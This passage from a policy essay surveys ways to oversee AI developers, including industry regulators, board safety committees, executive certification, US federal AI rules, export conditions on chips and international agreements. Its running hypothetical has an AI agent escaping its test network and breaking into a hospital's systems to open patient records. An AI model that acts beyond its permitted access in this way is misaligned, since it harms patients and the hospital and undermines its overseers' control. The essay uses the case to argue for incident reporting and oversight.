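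The idea gained powerful supporters in the summer of 2026. In June, Google published a plan for an AI body of this kind. In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body supervised by the federal government, and told Axios he wanted it running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it. None of these proposals appears to have produced a working body by early December.

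Thomas fills in details that these proposals left vague. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the industry body, regardless of who owned the developer. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would not have a vote. The body's staff would inspect developers' work from the choice of training data onwards, and would test models before release or internal use. Skilled engineers would cost about $1 million a year each. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for them, so no developer could threaten to withhold its fees.

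The industry body would need a government supervisor. The SEC has the most experience in that role, but lacks the experts and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Thomas would rather build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The supervisor could set a deadline for a rule on a given subject and write the rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one.

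The proposal would also let safety staff raise concerns outside their own company. Each developer would appoint safety officers to a joint committee with direct access to the body's board. An officer who knew about the hospital break-in could report it to the committee, although the law would have to protect officers who did so against their employer's wishes.

The industry could capture its own regulator. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, once served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, which did not expose him. FINRA later said that it had no authority over the advisory business he used for the fraud. Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three, and expects each developer to want its rivals inspected. That expectation is plausible for rules that hurt some developers more than others. But FINRA has thousands of members with different interests,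 while an AI body might have fewer than ten. All of them could prefer weak tests or rules that keep out newcomers.

Private companies and PBCs would have to obey because they could not otherwise sell their models, but that threat means little to a laboratory that sells nothing. A government laboratory might also be immune from fines. The self-regulatory body for the American electricity grid sets reliability standards that also cover federal power agencies. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that one of these agencies, the Southwestern Power Administration, did not have to pay a fine for breaking the standards, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity.

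### Safety committees and government directors

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their company law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are experts in the subject. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board, require regular safety audits and hold managers to the framework. They model the committee on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies.

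Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that the safety committee would cost start-ups money, but think the danger justifies it. The cost of three directors is trivial for a frontier developer but not for a firm with ten employees, so a law would need a size threshold. A greater difficulty is that the people who elect the board would also elect its safety experts. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates, but the association's members invest in the companies those candidates would oversee.

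Fan and Nguyen's committee would also be weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can stop a release. It would mainly advise and monitor, but it would still help in the hospital case by giving staff three directors to approach who understood what had happened. The rule would cover unlisted PBCs as well as ordinary start-ups, but apparently not Alphabet or Meta. A government laboratory has no board under state company law, so it would need a separate statute.

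McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a stronger measure, a federal charter that every AI developer would need. The regulator that issued it could set rules for the board, monitor the company and withdraw the charter if the company behaved dangerously. A developer could not avoid the requirement by moving from Delaware to Nevada, though it could by moving abroad. The regulator might also appoint one or a few directors, or send non-voting observers to board meetings.

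A government director would hear about a break-in only if managers told the board. Even then, directors normally have to keep board discussions confidential, so the charter would need to let the government director inform the regulator. The president could once appoint five of the 18 directors at both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage companies chartered by Congress. Presidential appointees sat on both boards in the early 2000s, but this did not stop the companies from misstating their earnings by billions of dollars.

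Extra directors could also weaken a safety structure that a PBC already has. If Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors and the government adds two, the trust will have elected only four of nine and will lose its majority. Lawmakers could avoid this by appointing observers instead of directors or by giving the trust another seat. At a state laboratory the measure would add almost nothing, because the government already appoints the people in charge.

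### Personal signatures

Executives of listed companies certify their financial reports, and *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes a similar duty for the leaders of AI developers. According to the paper, developers now report their own test results without outside checks, and their leaders face no personal liability for misrepresenting them. The proposal would combine personal certification with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body.

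An executive can certify accounts because accountants have agreed rules for preparing them. No comparable rules define a safe model, so a chief executive asked to certify safety would be signing a vague statement. Certifying facts would work better, such as which tests the company ran, what they found, and every time a model entered someone else's system without permission. A chief executive who knew that a model had broken into a hospital's system would then have to disclose the break-in or sign a false statement.

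Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executive knew the certification was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a healthcare company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rule. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Certification therefore needs a matching duty to set up a reporting line, so that executives can't protect themselves by staying uninformed.

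A signed safety statement is the board-level proposal that adapts most easily to state bodies, because it requires a responsible person and someone to receive the statement, but no shareholders. The heads of US federal agencies have had to report every year since 1982 on whether their internal controls work, and the head of a government laboratory could sign a safety statement in the same way. If that person knowingly signed a false statement, the government would have to decide whether to prosecute its own official.

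### Methods that rely on shareholders or a market

Most of these methods would work at a private company or a PBC with little change if a statute required them. A state laboratory lacks some of the pressures that make them effective.

| Method | Private company | PBC | State laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audit | Yes, if auditors have a right of access | Yes, and it could also test claims about the public benefit | Yes, but a bad result has no market cost |
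| Internal audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, reporting to the head of the agency or its governing board |
| Certification for legal protection | Yes, if it fears lawsuits | The same | Little incentive if it has immunity |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes | Rarely, because governments usually bear their own losses |
| Industry regulator | Yes | Yes | Only if it needs permission to sell, and fines may fail |
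| Board safety committee | Yes, but founders and investors usually choose its members | Yes, but it depends on who elects the board | Only under a separate statute |
| Government directors | Yes | Yes, with care for existing trusts | Adds almost nothing |
| Personal certification | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the government must police itself |

An audit requires only records, access and a competent auditor. Its effect on a listed company depends partly on investors, who may sell their shares or replace the directors if the auditor refuses to approve the accounts. A private developer has no daily share price, but a bad safety audit could still worry its lenders, insurers and potential investors. All of this applies equally to public benefit corporations.

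The US Defense Department has no shareholders who can sell their shares and push down the price when it fails an audit. It failed each of its first eight annual department-wide financial audits, from 2018 to 2025, mostly because it could not produce enough evidence for the auditors to reach an opinion. The audits did uncover equipment missing from its records, but Congress kept funding the department despite the failures. A state laboratory that failed a safety audit could likewise carry on unless a minister or legislature decided to stop it.

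## Ways to bind developers that belong to a state

A state laboratory has no shareholders, but it can still lose its budget, its supply of chips or its foreign customers. Its own government controls the budget, and other governments control much of its access to chips and foreign customers. Governments can also negotiate agreements that cover each other's laboratories.

### Budgets, auditors and courts

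A legislature's strongest power over a government developer is to stop paying for its work. In 2003 the US Congress used this power against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme for searching huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. Congress barred the Pentagon from using the system on Americans without congressional approval, and a few months later it removed the programme's funding. But a classified annex to the budget let some of the research continue, and journalists reported in 2006 that parts of it had moved to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

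Legislators can cut funding only for projects they know about, so they rely on national auditors and inspectors general. These officials can demand answers but cannot order an agency to change. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that 15 of 20 agencies had given incomplete or inaccurate lists of their AI uses. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

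Public-records law works only if an agency keeps records. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, an output or an audit trail becomes one depends partly on whether officials rely on it or circulate it. Officials may destroy some short-lived records once they no longer need them. According to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026), staff who use AI for "personal convenience" need not keep the results.

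The guidance is mainly about staff who use chatbots to draft and summarise, and it suits that purpose better than it suits agents. If a federal laboratory's agent broke into the hospital, its activity log might be the only evidence. The log would probably become a record once staff used it to investigate, but an unread log might not, and the agency might delete it before a journalist could obtain it. A rule that agencies must keep agents' logs for a fixed period would solve this cheaply.

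Courts can order an agency to obey a statute, but the person suing needs a law that gives them a claim, and the government's own AI rules do not give them one.

### The American rules for federal agencies

The main rules are in a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) regulates how agencies use AI, with the strictest duties for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Examples include diagnosing patients, controlling traffic and deciding who receives benefits. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

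1. test the system before using it and plan how to reduce the risks;
2. assess its likely effects, have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment, and get the signature of the official who accepts the risk;
3. monitor it for harm;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give people affected by a decision a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
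7. let users and the public comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from most of the practices.

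Agencies also decide which of their own uses are high-impact. OMB presumes that screening job applicants is a high-impact use. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably are not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office may be right, because a tool that helps a recruiter need not be the principal basis for a decision. But an agency that wants to avoid the duties can describe almost any tool as only helping someone decide.

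For an agency that trains its own models, the exemptions matter more than the duties.

| Part of the government | Must it follow the minimum practices? | Must it publish a list of its AI uses? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian agency deciding on benefits | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian agency doing research with AI | Usually only if it is building a tool for agency use | The same |
| National laboratory run by a contractor | Not as an agency in its own right | Not as an agency in its own right |
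| Defense Department, ordinary systems | Yes | No |
| Intelligence agency | No | No |
| National security system at any agency | No | No |

Contractors run Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge, which have some of the government's most powerful computers. OMB uses a legal definition of "agency" that excludes contractor-run laboratories. But the memorandum covers AI that others develop on an agency's behalf, so the Energy Department, which owns these laboratories, might still be responsible for a tool they built for it. A laboratory that trained a general-purpose model for science could claim the research exemption.

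Suppose a civilian agency built the hospital agent for its own use, so no exemption applies. OMB's rules require the agency to test the agent before relying on it, but not to confine it during the test, which is when it broke in. They also don't require anyone to tell the hospital. The older duty to report security incidents to CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, would help more.

### When the work is classified

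National security systems are, broadly, the computers that the government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons. In 2024 the Biden administration issued separate AI rules for these systems, which applied until June 2026. The rules banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons, and set minimum practices for others.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its guidance on 5 June. It requires AI in the "national security enterprise" to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping its use lawful. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies have little instruction on how to meet these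 aims and no replacement for the old list of banned uses.

The new memorandum ordered a governance policy within 90 days and new testing methods within 120 days. The policy was to be as consistent with OMB's rules for civilian agencies as appropriate. The policy and testing methods could address much of EPIC's criticism. The policy was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the government has issued it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders could not judge the full set of rules even if the policy were public.

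Testing has also moved further from public view. The Biden administration sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, for voluntary testing. The new approach brings testing in-house, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Military testers may know more about how soldiers will use a model, but they work for the department that wants to use it.

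NSPM-11 would do little for the hospital. It defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, but none of its orders use the term. An agent that works perfectly but enters the wrong computer has neither problem. NSPM-12, a companion memorandum on cybersecurity, is more promising. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that it sets deadlines for work on incident reporting and lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives across the government. The director could order every agency to disconnect a faulty agent, but only after learning of the break-in.

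Secrecy also makes it harder for courts to act as a check. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. The hospital would have the same problem if it suspected a secret AI agent but could not prove which agency ran it.

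Inspectors general with security clearances and members of the congressional intelligence committees can still read secret files. But they are few, most are not AI specialists, and they cannot show what they find to an outside expert or explain it to voters. As a result, a mistake that a university researcher would spot in a published model may go unnoticed for years.

The government could warn the hospital without revealing the programme. The FBI already tells companies about intrusions into their networks without explaining how it learned of them. A classified laboratory could give the FBI the hospital's name and a list of the affected systems, and the FBI could then tell the hospital what to repair. Congress could make such warnings mandatory and require each agency to publish the number of these incidents a year later.

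### State-owned companies and the OECD guidelines

Ownership gives a government another way to bind a developer. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes "state-corporate fusion", in which a government steers AI through investment funds and state-owned companies, and supports them with money and favourable regulation. It gives China as an example. State-owned companies are also becoming more important in the world economy, rising from 34 of the 500 largest companies by revenue in 2000 to 126 in 2023, according to the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024).

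The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommends nearly the opposite of fusion. *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025) contains the guidelines, which OECD members revised in May 2024. Under them, governments should separate the officials who act as owners of state companies from those who regulate the market, and should not exempt state companies from laws that bind competitors. A state-owned company should meet the same disclosure and auditing standards as a listed one, with an internal audit function and a yearly independent audit, so that the public can hold it to account at least as well as shareholders can hold a listed company.

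The guidelines also advise that politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not sit on its board. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs the AI company Humain, which clearly conflicts with that advice. But Saudi Arabia is not an OECD member, and the guidelines do not legally bind even members.

The disclosure standard is better than American securities law in one respect, because the material matters it covers can include subjects that greatly concern the public or the state as owner. A state-owned developer could therefore report the hospital break-in because the public would care about it, even if it cost the company very little. The report would probably still come out only once a year.

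Evidence on compliance with the guidelines is mixed. In the OECD's *Disclosure, transparency and accountability of SOEs* (2024), 55% of jurisdictions held unlisted state-owned companies to the same disclosure requirements as listed ones, and 43% had weaker requirements. About half required independent outside audits of their state-owned companies, and a third required them only for some. A golden share can count as state control if its powers are strong enough, yet countries seldom disclosed vetoes and similar control rights. The guidelines have therefore not led to disclosure of arrangements such as China's golden shares.

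These figures mostly describe what governments require, not what companies do. They also provide little information about the main state developers, because the OECD's detailed comparison of 40 countries does not include China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The guidelines do not apply to agencies that carry out ordinary government functions, and they might not apply to a research body such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute unless much of its work is commercial.

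### Conditions on chips

Foreign governments cannot audit the UAE's laboratories, but they can block chip sales to them. US companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the US government requires licences to export them to many countries. No country controls the whole supply chain, however. Taiwanese companies make about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has about 90% of the market for the machines that print them, according to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*.

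In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Under the two main conditions described in a White House summary, the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and would bring its national security rules closer to America's, with strong protections against diverting American technology. The US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres.

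That November the department let Humain and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the state, each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department would oversee. Members of Congress and the Biden administration had previously scrutinised G42 over apparent links to Chinese companies and to makers of surveillance tools.

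The published conditions cover who gets the chips and who profits from them, but do not require a laboratory to test its models or report a break-in. Still, they show that a government will accept foreign supervision of its data centres in return for chips. The department could also require licence holders to report within a day any unauthorised entry by a model running on these chips, so that officials in Washington could warn organisations at risk, such as hospitals.

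The department could enforce that condition by refusing later shipments, but chips already delivered would keep working. It might also hesitate, because the same deals bring American companies sales and investment. Some laboratories also need very few chips. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) reports that the latest Falcon model at the time used about 256 Nvidia H100s rented from Amazon's cloud. That is less than 1% of the number in G42's licence. Renting a chip that stays in an American data centre has generally not counted as exporting it, so a condition would have to cover cloud companies too.

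### Markets, contracts and trade agreements

A government can also set conditions for selling models in its market, as the EU's AI Act does. Italy tested this power in January 2025, when its data protection authority asked DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, what personal data the company collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's models from other websites.

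Public contracts have the same weakness. A government that buys a model can demand prompt notice of any break-in, as the Sichuan provincial government did of Huawei. But Chavez found that most government-backed models are free to download, so there is often no contract to put this demand in. In the US, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets terms for the language models that agencies buy, but it does not apply them to free, open-source models, for which agencies should only make their own checks.

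A government can use its contracts to remove a safety check as well as to add one. NSPM-11 requires American security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against such policies, although they may grant waivers of up to a year. According to the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the policy targets companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The rule protects soldiers from losing a system in combat, but it also means that if a military unit's agent broke into the hospital, the company that trained the model could not switch it off without the government's approval.

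Trade agreements can bind a foreign state-owned company without any purchase. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Vietnam and Britain, has a chapter on large state-controlled commercial companies. These companies must buy and sell on commercial terms, and members may not give them support that harms other members' businesses. Regulators must treat them impartially, and courts must be able to hear civil claims over a foreign state-owned company's commercial activity in their country, which weakens sovereign immunity.

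A CPTPP member can also ask another member for information about a state-owned company, including its ownership, officials on its board, its revenue and any legal immunity, if it explains how the company's activities may affect trade. This would help a competitor who suspected a hidden subsidy, but not the hospital, because breaking into a computer is not a trade practice and only a member government could bring a complaint under the agreement. The chapter on state-owned companies would not cover a non-commercial laboratory. China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021, but neither it nor the United States is a member.

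Negotiators could add a chapter on AI to a trade agreement and include a duty to report incidents. The agreement would already provide a way to enforce that duty, since a country that wins a trade dispute can eventually raise tariffs on the loser. But trade agreements normally let a government withhold information it considers vital to its security, and a government would probably make that claim about its most powerful models.

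### Promises made in Seoul, Strasbourg and New Delhi

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers made voluntary promises about their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to build or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

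The Technology Innovation Institute was the clearest state developer among the signatories. G42 also signed, as did Zhipu, a Chinese company with local government investors, and Mistral, in which France's public investment bank holds a stake. G42 published its framework on time, with thresholds for biological threats and offensive hacking. The other three missed the deadline, and the institute does not appear to have published a framework since. Nobody could penalise it for missing the deadline, although its models are well behind the frontier and so are unlikely to come near the dangers the promise was meant to address.

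G42's framework could help prevent a break-in by leading staff to notice that an agent had become good at hacking and to restrict it. The Seoul commitments do not require a developer to tell a victim about a break-in after it happens.

Treaties are more binding but contain larger exceptions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Unusually, the convention applies primarily to public authorities and those who act for them. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, provide independent oversight and give people a way to complain. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

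The convention would suit the hospital well if a civilian laboratory were responsible. It generally excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, but it covers tests that could interfere with human rights, and an agent that opens patients' records interferes with their privacy. The convention also requires governments to record relevant information about systems that could seriously affect rights and, where appropriate, to give it to the people affected. But each country decides how to do this, and the convention does not set the kind of deadline a hospital needs.

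Most of this would not apply to a military laboratory, because the convention does not cover national defence. Countries also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights treaties. In practice, each government decides which of its activities count as defence or national security.

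After a summit in New Delhi in February, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the largest agreement of 2026, a voluntary declaration that called for secure and trustworthy AI. A government could hide a break-in without violating it.

### Why verification is hard

Governments rarely accept burdensome limits on their own laboratories unless they can check that rivals obey them. Arms control worked best when inspectors could count large objects. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. AI limits are harder to check because a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is forecasting the weather or training an agent to hack.

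Inspectors could count chips instead, but even a small undercount would matter. Suppose a country has 500,000 advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The other 25,000 could reach the computing threshold in the American state laws in about four months, or train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four days. Engineers have proposed chips that report their location or keep a tamper-proof record of their work, which would help inspectors account for more of them, but a country that makes its own chips could leave these features out.

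A break-in is harder to verify than a training run, because it uses little computing power and the evidence is mostly in the laboratory's own logs. An inspector who read those logs would also learn what the model could do, and perhaps how to attack it. Governments would allow inspections only if the inspectors could confirm a few facts, such as whether an agent had left its test network, without seeing the rest of the logs.

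A state can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections, as the Soviet Union did with the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. It helped to create the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's role until 1992. As in the hospital case, the people harmed by an accident at a state laboratory did not know the source of the harm.

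### Whether anything binds an unwilling major power

These instruments may seem useless against a government powerful enough to ignore them. China can make some of its own chips and has a huge home market. The United States designs most of the leading chips, so it is largely immune to the strongest outside pressure. Its president can also rewrite the rules for secret systems in a day. No foreign court or trade panel could force either country to open a military laboratory.

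This is a strong argument against relying on outside force, but most governments that train models are not major powers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia need American chips, and the Swiss universities must obey Swiss courts and work within a budget that parliament approves. Even in a major power, the legislature can bind civilian laboratories. Congress ended most of Total Information Awareness without any foreign country having a say.

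Major powers also accept some limits that serve their own interests. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent collisions between their warships, because neither wanted an accident to start a war. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check the other's compliance, but each would endanger itself by cheating.

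The closest precedent for the hospital case is a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Governments negotiated the convention within six months. It applies to state-run reactors, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined.

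An agreement of this kind for AI would require a government to notify another country whenever its models entered that country's systems without authorisation. It would not limit what anyone could build, so major powers would give up little by signing. They would have less reason to comply than they do with nuclear accidents, because a break-in produces no radiation for a neighbour to detect. However, security teams and foreign intelligence services do discover some intrusions, and if a government had hidden an accident, the victim might treat it as a deliberate attack. The duty would probably not cover military laboratories, at least at first, just as the nuclear convention leaves notification of weapons accidents voluntary.
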